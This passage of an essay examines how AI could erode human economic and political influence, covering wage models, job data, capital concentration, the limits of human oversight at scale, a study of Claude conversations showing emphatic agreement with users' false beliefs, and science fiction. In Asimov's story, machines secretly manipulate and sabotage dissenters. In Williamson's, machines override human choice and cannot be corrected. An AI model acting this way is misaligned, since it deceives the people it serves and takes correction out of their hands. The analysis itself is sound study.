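Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask how wages depend on that assumption. They rank tasks by complexity and model automation as moving up the ranking. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, automation reaches it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no maximum and enough of the work is highly complex, people always have something left to do, and wages can keep rising.

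They run one scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and another in which it takes five, based on a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023. In both, wages collapse as full automation approaches. Slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but society would forgo a growing fraction of its output.

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but never fall below their old level in Restrepo's, partly because the models have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that had no compute at all. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already use plenty of capital, and full automation lets the owners use that capital without them. Korinek and Suh's starting point is closer to the present. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) estimates that industrialisation raised the average return to labour to about 20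 times what people need to subsist, because labour was the scarce input, and finds no reason for labour to remain so.

Some critics think that one ingredient will stay scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that machines have often found physical skills harder than reasoning. In its version of the economy, output depends on cognitive work multiplied by physical work:

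output = A × (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

If AI can never do some essential physical task, the labour share settles at β instead of falling to zero. If β is 0.1, workers earn 10% of national income. In Restrepo's economy, a strike by all workers when they earned that share would cut output by 10%. Here it would reduce output to zero, because output is multiplied by a labour term that would itself be zero. The labour share is therefore a poor guide to workers' leverage unless we also know whether the economy could run without them. The effect of a strike would also depend heavily on how many workers joined. If only half of them stopped, output would fall by just 7% (1 − 0.5^0.1).

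*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is checking AI's work. Companies could deploy vast numbers of AI workers whose output looks useful but isn't, and unless people verified it, the damage would build up unnoticed. "Humans will indeed be missed", the paper answers Restrepo, as the ones who decide what to aim for, check the results and accept liability. This is plausible as long as people are better than AI at checking AI. But a few thousand expert verifiers could then have enormous leverage while everybody else had none, as with the 500 technicians who could repair the power lines.

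### The job figures of 2026

Firms are still learning to use AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. Of these firms, 67% reported using generative AI, which produces text, images and code, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains.

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in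 the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

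Whether AI caused any of this is disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think the AI diagnosis is flawed. Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because they began to climb in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups stayed at 18 percentage points. Controlling for education cut it to nine points. That could mean that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at what people learn at college.

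Exposed occupations also boomed in the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. But that return was complete by November 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards. A more serious problem is that the pattern is much weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the survey shows a gap of about two points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the ADP data. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations.

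France looks broadly similar. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. Youth hiring has also declined in Canada, but Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

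These studies can show which workers are affected first, but not where the change ends, because the competing theories make much the same predictions for the early years. In Restrepo's gradual transition, total wages rise throughout while the labour share falls towards zero. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages hold up until automation is nearly complete. One would expect stable employment in 2026 if those models were right, but also if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The 19% gap among the youngest workers, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, doesn't settle which is right. It would be more telling if the young people whom firms didn't hire found no comparable work elsewhere, or if experienced workers began to show the same gap.

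### Living on capital

If wages stop mattering, people could still have economic influence through what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed labour. Extra hammers are of little use without extra people to swing them, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth, and nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

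Ownership is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American income at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public shares at well over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is real estate, typically their own homes, which robot factories don't use as capital. Many of the fastest-growing companies also stay private, so small investors can't buy shares in them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

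Even if everyone earned the same return on investments, ordinary people's share of wealth would shrink if they reinvested a smaller part of their returns than the rich, and people without wages have to live on their returns. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that equally good AI investment advice would give everyone the same return and freeze existing inequality in place. But that would also require everyone to reinvest at the same rate.

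Suppose ordinary households own 30% of a country's capital and a small group of large owners has the other 70%. Everyone earns the same return. The households spend half of theirs and reinvest the rest, and the large owners spend a tenth. If *s* is the households' starting share and their wealth is multiplied each year by *g* while the large owners' is multiplied by *G*, then after *t* years

share = *s* × *g*^*t* ÷ (*s* × *g*^*t* + (1 − *s*) × *G*^*t*)

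With a return of 10%, *g* is 1.05 and *G* is 1.09. With a return of 30%, which is conceivable in an economy where robots build robots, *g* is 1.15 and *G* is 1.27.

| Annual return | Large owners reinvest | Households' share after 30 years | Households' wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | half, like the households | 30% | 66 times larger |
| 10% | nine-tenths | 12% | 4.3 times larger |
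| 30% | nine-tenths | 2.1% | 66 times larger |

The households in the bottom row are extremely rich by present standards but own a tiny share of all capital. Faster growth shrinks that share further, because differences in saving compound at a higher rate. Their influence as customers also shrinks. They do 68% of all consumer spending at the start, because the large owners spend so little, and about 10% after 30 years. If the large owners also earned 35% a year through private investments, the households' share of capital would end at 0.8%.

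This could happen without anyone behaving badly. It would stop if the households lived more frugally or the large owners' heirs squandered their inheritance, though Trammell and Patel expect trusts and similar devices to make squandering harder. They propose a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) categorizes the main proposals for sharing the proceeds.

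Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labour share reaches zero only under one of two extreme conditions: machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps accumulating for ever. The second would require the yearly return on each additional machine to exceed its loss in value plus the 3–5% that savers want for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value annually because fast progress makes it obsolete. The return would then have to stay above roughly 33%, however many machines there already were. Albrecht finds it easier to believe that capital's share of income would rise to perhaps 70% and level off.

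He also argues that the tax would backfire. If savers require a certain after-tax return, taxing capital leads people to build less of it until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. This is a strong objection to taxing capital early, while workers still depend on machines to be productive. It is weaker in an economy like Restrepo's, where wages are the same with ten million units of compute as with ten billion.

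Albrecht may well be right that the labour share is unlikely to fall to zero, but people could lose most of their influence long before it did. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is also sceptical of the scenario. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* summarises one of its arguments, which is that people have found new jobs after every earlier technological revolution, and that podcasters like Patel did not exist 20 years ago. Restrepo's economy could also have many podcasters, but they would be doing supplementary work for less than it would cost to replace them with compute, and the economy would keep growing if they all stopped.

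### Would the property still be theirs?

The households' 2.1% has value only while others respect their claim to it. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan describes a world around 2100 in which AI systems do basically all the work and people live off the land and corporations they own. Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues that humanity's entire stake in such a world depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. The owners could hardly defend these rights by force, because AI would also run the police, the courts and the army.

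*On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that today's shareholders will end up owning space, and expects superintelligence to wipe out all existing structures, including property. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes the related criticism that economic models in general change a few parameters and assume the rest of society stays the same. Restrepo's model is open to this criticism because it assumes competitive markets in which people keep whatever they earn. Japan's samurai are a discouraging precedent, since the government replaced their stipends with bonds that soon lost much of their value to inflation.

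Still, people who can't defend their property often keep it. Pensioners, for example, own a great deal, though they would lose any fight over it. *The case for AI property rights* (Assadi) gives a reason AI systems might leave human property alone. If many of them traded with one another under the existing rules, taking people's property would show them all that the rules no longer protected anyone. An older system might support the rules as protection against newer, more capable ones, much as workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old.

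Assadi says that this works only if the AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to other rules. A single AI that had overtaken everyone else would have nobody to alarm by switching. Systems that were superhumanly good at coordinating could agree to protect one another and exclude anyone without that ability. They could also agree to protect all AIs and exclude humans, a rule that would be easy to state and would threaten none of them.

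For such reasons Assadi and Patel want AI systems to have a stake in the property system, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that all further regulation would have to build on basic private law rights for AI. Such ownership might make human property safer, but it would add to the dilution. An AI system that owned capital and had no living expenses could reinvest its entire return. Its capital would then grow by 30% a year, compared with 15% for the households, so it would outgrow them faster than any of the large owners in the table.

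People could also lose their property to other people. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support. They answer that "real power" can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that a society might deliberately keep such power widely shared, as people go to the gym once their jobs no longer keep them fit. It is hard to see how this would work, because enough destructive power to make a government listen would also let a small group hold everyone else hostage. The government would then have a motive and a defensible reason to take that power away.

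## Can people steer systems they cannot follow?

People might avoid these dangers to their income and property and still not be in control. Even if AI systems did nearly all the work, the law gave people the final word, and every system faithfully carried out its orders, people would still need to know enough to give good orders. They would have to keep up with the number of decisions, judge advice they can't check, avoid relying on that advice so much that they stop judging it, and know enough about what is possible to ask for it.

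### What 40 reviewers can read

An agency employs 40 people to review decisions that AI systems make for a large city. Each reviewer can examine five decisions properly in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 minutes. In 250 working days the staff can review 40 × 5 × 250 = 50,000 decisions, which in the first year is all of them. After the total has doubled *n* times,

share reviewed = 1 ÷ 2^*n*

| Doublings | Decisions a year | Share reviewed properly | Time for each if staff look at all of them | Staff needed to review all of them properly |
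|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 100% | 96 minutes | 40 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50% | 48 minutes | 80 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 12.5% | 12 minutes | 320 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 3.1% | 3 minutes | 1,280 |
| 10 | 51.2 million | 0.1% | 5.6 seconds | 40,960 |

Ten doublings take a decade if the total doubles every year, or a little over three years if it doubles every four months. Software that made each reviewer ten times faster would offset only about 3.3 doublings.

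Random sampling does much better. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, a random 50,000 of the 51.2 million will include about 50 bad ones, which is enough to estimate the error rate fairly well. A sample of the same size would give about as good an estimate if the total were a thousand times larger. But if only one of the 51.2 million decisions is disastrous, the sample has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including it.

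People can also set rules and leave the individual cases to others, as parliaments do with pensions. The town council showed that people can delegate nearly everything and keep a good deal of influence, provided they keep the large decisions. Somebody then has to find those among 51.2 million decisions, and if an AI system does the sorting, the reviewers depend on how well it identifies what matters to them. Some large decisions are also the combined result of many small ones. A thousand permits to turn a shop into a warehouse might each be reasonable but together leave the city without shops, without any reviewer having seen a proposal to close them.

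AI companies already have a version of this problem. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck. This means people are still reviewing code, but a company could remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

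### Advice that nobody can check

More time would not always help, because a reviewer may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. But some work is far easier to check than to do. Anyone can try a key in a lock without being a locksmith, and a computer can check a suitably written proof that no person has read. People seem to delegate work like this first. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers tended to give Claude tasks they could easily "sniff-check", boring tasks, and tasks where mistakes mattered little. Most employees said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

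Many political decisions can't be checked by trying them out. Suppose an AI system recommends a pension reform whose effects will take 40 years to appear. The councillors can't test the reform or follow the calculations behind it. They could look at the system's record, but that would consist mostly of advice that produced quick and measurable results. A system that has been right about traffic 10,000 times could still be wrong about pensions, particularly about what people would accept as fair.

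The councillors could also ask a second system. If each system is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement will make the councillors more confident without making the answer more reliable. To find out whether the systems make the same mistakes, the councillors need cases where they already know the right answer, and they have hardly any for 40-year reforms.

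Once an AI has better judgement than the people in charge, overruling it also tends to make decisions worse. Suppose the councillors pick the better of two options 70% of the time, and the AI picks it 95% of the time. The town gets the better option 70% of the time if they insist on their own choice whenever they disagree with the AI, and 95% of the time if they never insist. Councillors who care about the town will learn to keep quiet, even though they still have a vote. Anthropic has tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. If it keeps rising, researchers who trust their own judgement at these points will delay the work more and more often.

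Deferring makes sense if the AI system has understood what the councillors want. But the 95% figure depends on a standard for which option is better, and the councillors might not share that standard. A system that was willing to obey but had slightly misread their wishes would give advice that looked just as good to people who couldn't check it.

### A million and a half conversations

People already rely on AI for personal decisions. For *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), four researchers, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, the narrower kind that affects an individual user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

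Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead her into believing that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking jobs above wildlife when she actually values wildlife more. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to write her public comment, the comment might misstate her position.

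A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. It has severe potential to distort values if the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant, and severe potential to distort actions if the user leaves it many decisions in different parts of life.

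| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort values | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
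| Moderate or severe potential, society and culture | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

The overall rates are low partly because software accounts for about 40% of conversations. Even so, the researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. If these were spread randomly across users, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one in a year. More likely, a few people have many of them. The study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it did not measure how they are distributed among users.

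Some users sought confirmation of a belief, got emphatic agreement from the assistant, and built on its answer. This was far more common than the assistant inventing a falsehood, which was rare. Others asked what to write to a partner and sent the reply word for word, and some came back and said "it wasn't me". The most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support had collapsed.

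In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated above average, whether it concerned beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were above average even when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, probably because the signs of this often include regret.

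Companies train assistants partly on what people prefer, so the researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the model's highest-scoring reply from as many as 32 did not change the rate of such answers much. Training on preferences may therefore be less harmful than users' thumbs ratings suggest, but it doesn't reliably correct the problem.

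In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, though it stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

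The study covers one company's product, and its main sample covers one week. A model made by the same company produced the ratings. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The screening also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Users rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. The researchers also point out that deference isn't always harmful, since patients defer to doctors for good reason.

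The definition concerns one person at a time, which is a bigger gap when it comes to the public's influence. A voter who asks an assistant which party suits her, and gets a fairly good answer, hardly counts as disempowered. But if 30 million voters ask the same assistant, its small errors all push in the same direction. The researchers also see a connection to gradual disempowerment through work. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, the economy could drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs.

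### Who leads the research?

AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones, so their reliance on AI affects everybody else. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, than AI that collaborates.

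Anthropic produced the estimate by having its own models rate the work. They can cover far more of it than people could read, but they may have the same blind spots as the system they are rating. The figure also depends on how one distinguishes helping from leading. As with the council's bus stops and power stations, some work matters more than other work, so 26% of the work could be much more or much less than 26% of what matters. The company had reasons to prefer both a high figure and a low one, since it was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Even so, the figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and moderate bias in the ratings probably couldn't explain all of that rise unless the bias also changed.

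In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The evaluators thought that help from AI explained much of this.

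Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. That concern is sensible, and it will apply to nearly everything worth knowing about how AI builds AI. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who had access to it were quite uncertain about it.

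The same problem affects Anthropic's own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models, as of mid-July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If experts with access to internal data can't tell whether a system has crossed a threshold, a legislature that wrote that threshold into law would have trouble enforcing it.

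Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Wheatley notes that Anthropic also considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. An outsider could find out how much computing power went into AI research but still be unable to tell who or what had decided the direction of that research.

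### What would ants ask for?

A patient and honest AI with unlimited time would still need to know what people wanted. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people might be unable to tell it. A superintelligence would have options that nobody had imagined, and human concepts might describe them poorly. He can't give examples of such options, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and that the humans do what the ants want in the ants' own terms.

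He tells the story through invented memoirs by the humans. In one, they build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but they never learn any science, and when a disease comes they watch the colonies die. In another, they are free to act as they like and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

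Tighter instructions cause other problems. If the humans may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. If the humans must leave the ant hill alone but may do anything else, they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it. The ants stay on Earth, though some might have liked to live in slightly different hills on other planets.

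People, unlike ants, can ask for an explanation. A helpful AI could describe each option in terms people understand and then do what they choose. Two memoirs by Conitzer explore related cases with humans and ants. In one, the humans may only inform the ants. They convey where food and predators are, but the ants cannot understand infectious disease, and a fungus kills them. In the other, a council of humans has given up on explaining and tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand. After much disagreement, it has some of them accelerated to nearly the speed of light. There may be no right answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants.

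Conitzer accepts that explanation could work if superintelligence were only modestly beyond us, so that a talented person could almost reach its understanding of any one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then give useful input, with a lot of effort and help. But he suspects that some important things lie beyond human comprehension, and mentions that a century of quantum physics has not given us a good intuitive grasp of it. The example is less discouraging than he suggests, because people without that grasp have designed computer chips that depend on quantum physics, and voters who know none of it have sensible views about whether they want a nuclear power station nearby.

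To choose well, people often need to know an option's consequences but very little about how it works. A patient needs no chemistry to choose between two more years with constant nausea and one year without it. The ants' problem is that they couldn't understand even "spray this and your young will live". People could understand the equivalent, so a translator answers much of the argument when an option's effects are things they already care about.

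The translator would still have to decide what to mention. A plan for a whole society might have 10,000 consequences, of which a council could consider ten. An honest translator might report that nobody would get dementia again and that everyone would have more free time. The translator could just as accurately report that children would leave home at 12 and that most people would lose interest in the past. The council might approve the plan after hearing the first summary and reject it after hearing the second. To choose the right ten consequences, the translator would already need to know what the councillors cared about most.

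People could improve on this by asking what a critic would say or what their grandchildren would be most likely to regret, and by comparing several translators, perhaps including AI representatives that each worked for one person. This would work better for choices between familiar goods than for a plan that changed people's values, because the grandchildren might regret nothing about a life that the councillors would have found appalling. The councillors would have to decide whose opinion counted, and they couldn't settle that from an explanation of the facts.

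Some options might also be good or bad in ways for which people have no concept, and an honest translator could only tell them so. People could reject all such options. They would then keep control but miss whatever good those options offered, as they would if they limited what AI could do in the first place. Conitzer allows that this might be tolerable, provided people admit what they are giving up. Otherwise they would have to trust the AI's judgement. He thinks they could do so more comfortably if moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong which a superintelligence might discover. But those facts might not favour humans. He asks whether people would accept it if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If they had already told the AI to do whatever was right, it would be too late to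 object.

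## Why do stories about superintelligence leave people so little to do?

Conitzer wrote about ants because he couldn't describe what a superintelligence would think of. Novelists had the same difficulty decades earlier, and they also needed plots, which usually depend on a character whose choice changes the outcome and whose reasoning the reader can follow. In a detective story with a superintelligence, the machine would name the murderer before the detective could start investigating. If the writer makes the machine the detective, readers can learn its conclusion, but neither they nor the writer can follow its reasoning.

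Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem early in his career. He proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, the field's most influential magazine editor. Campbell replied, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to the Lifeboat Foundation, which takes the anecdote from one of Vinge's story collections.

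In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that nobody could say much about what came afterwards. He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first. Those who tried to work out honestly what technology might do "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put godlike minds millions of years in the future, but now even a story about travel between the planets ought to include them.

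Vinge distinguished between two kinds of superhuman mind. One is like ours but much faster, and a writer can portray it by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in a second. The other differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight, and by the same reasoning, no amount of extra time would let a writer portray this second kind.

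Vernor Vinge got around this problem by keeping superintelligent minds out of the story. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he mentioned two ways to do this. A writer can have an enormous disaster set technology back, or can do what he did in *A Fire Upon the Deep* and divide the galaxy into zones where the laws of nature permit different amounts of progress. Superintelligence is possible only in the outermost zone. People further in can still have adventures and make choices that matter, but only because Vinge invented a law of physics to protect them.

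### A universe without calculators

In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people do the work of thinking machines because such machines are banned. Thousands of years before the story begins, people fought a war against them, and their religion still commands, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Plough's *maniacal visions* traces the idea to Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), which discusses at length how machines might develop. Ray Blank points out that Herbert's characters travel between the stars without even a pocket calculator. Advisers train from childhood to calculate like computers, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild foresee a safe course by taking spice, a drug that comes from a single desert planet.

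In *Dune*, a young nobleman named Paul Atreides loses his father and the planet Arrakis to a rival family backed by the Emperor. He hides among the desert people, leads them in a revolt, and wins by threatening to destroy all the spice. The Guild's navigators can't steer starships without it, so the Guild takes his side and the Emperor has to give up his throne. Paul has this leverage only because computers aren't allowed to fly the ships. If the Guild could have bought a navigation program, it wouldn't have needed the spice.

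In *Dune*, the ban on thinking machines means that human decisions shape events, but most people have no say in them. An emperor, a few dozen noble families and a transport monopoly make those decisions. Even Paul, who foresees that his followers will fight a holy war in his name, can't stop them.

The ban also has to hold everywhere. Vinge cites *Dune* and thinks such a law would fail, because automation gives so great an advantage in business and war that forbidding it only ensures somebody else gets it first. In Herbert's novel, people obey the ban out of religious horror, after a war nobody wants to repeat. That horror is a stronger motive than a treaty, but the story assumes that people won the war.

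### The errors in "The Evitable Conflict"

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), huge computers called the Machines run the world's economy, and their designers have made it impossible for them to harm humanity. Stephen Byerley, who holds the highest office on Earth, notices small failures. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine has fallen behind. The Machines refuse to explain. Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who resent taking a computer's advice, is ignoring the Machines on purpose, and he plans to outlaw it.

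Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells Byerley that outlawing the Society would be futile because nobody can disobey the Machines in any way that matters. They treat each act of disobedience as data and allow for it next time. Suppose a director always makes 10% less steel than the Machine tells him to. If the Machine needs 900 tonnes, it tells him to make 1,000, and he makes 900 thinking he has defied it. The Machines also deliberately caused the failures that worried Byerley. Each failure made a member of the Society lose his position, while doing him as little other harm as possible.

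Byerley is in much the same position as the town council whose rejections came back reworded. His authority is only for show, and all he achieves in the story is to find this out. (An earlier story in the series strongly hints that he is a robot himself.) Asimov makes a plot of this by writing a mystery, so the characters can discover what is going on even if they can't change it. Because the Machines don't explain themselves, he also doesn't have to invent an explanation that only a superintelligence could think of.

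When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." She argues that people were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand. This is a poor argument because the Machines adjust to what people learn about them, and a flood doesn't. People can use what they learn about floods to keep their houses drier, but they gain nothing by learning about the Machines.

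The Machines care about people's welfare, and would change course if something else became good for humanity. But they take no account of what people think is good for them. Calvin speculates that they may be leading humanity back to farming villages, or towards a rigid caste system, and keeping quiet because people would object.

All of this assumes that the Machines are never wrong about what is good for people, and that their built-in loyalty holds. Vinge doubted that such loyalty would survive competition. He expected any rules strict enough to make a machine safe to also make it less capable than a machine without them, so rival builders would favour the more dangerous kind.

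### Guarding men from harm

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) don't hide anything. The hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a gleaming new shop on a block that had been vacant. A humanoid, a small black machine, greets him by name and offers to discuss liquidating his business. The humanoids' motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm". That evening Underhill mends a sagging screen on the kitchen door with a hammer and nails, and enjoys it more than anything else in his day.

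The humanoids put the part of their motto about guarding people from harm ahead of the part about obeying them. According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, they remove human choice wherever they think it is against people's interests, and they lobotomise anyone who won't accept this. Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built the humanoids to protect people and made sure no human could tamper with them. He and Underhill try to destroy the distant machine that controls the humanoids, but fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and remembers nothing. Underhill hurriedly assures them he is happy too. On the drive home he sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

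People in this story have no influence, and the humanoids don't pretend otherwise. This outcome depends on two conditions. First, the humanoids put no limit on how much risk they will remove, and since almost any choice that matters can turn out badly, people have hardly any such choices left. Second, nobody can correct the humanoids. Sledge had a respectable reason for making them this way, because a tyrant could take over a machine that people can correct. Humanoids that tolerated more risk might have let Underhill keep his hammer, but he would still have had no say in how much risk they allowed.

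### The power station in France

In a much older story, *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people lose control to a machine that may not be intelligent at all. They live alone in underground rooms, where buttons produce food, music, baths and literature. One of them, Vashti, lectures on the history of music to an audience she sees only on a screen. The Machine is still a human tool in theory, with a Central Committee in charge of it, but the committee announces changes that nobody seems to have decided on, and people have begun to pray to the instruction manual.

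In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a gasping noise starts to spoil Vashti's music, and she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the committee refuses to answer. Eventually it admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. People find this so frank that they stop complaining, although their beds no longer arrive. When the light begins to fail, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works.

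In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the complaints procedure gives people the appearance of a say, though nobody designed it to deceive them. Vashti's society has lost control because it depends completely on the Machine, which nobody understands as a whole. The people who understood it left full instructions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a part. When Vashti's son Kuno recognises the signs and warns her that the Machine is stopping, she laughs at him. Only the exiles, who can live on the surface without the Machine, have a future.

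Forster also needed the Machine to stop so that his story could end. If it had been able to repair itself, Vashti would have gone on lecturing.

### The player and his employers

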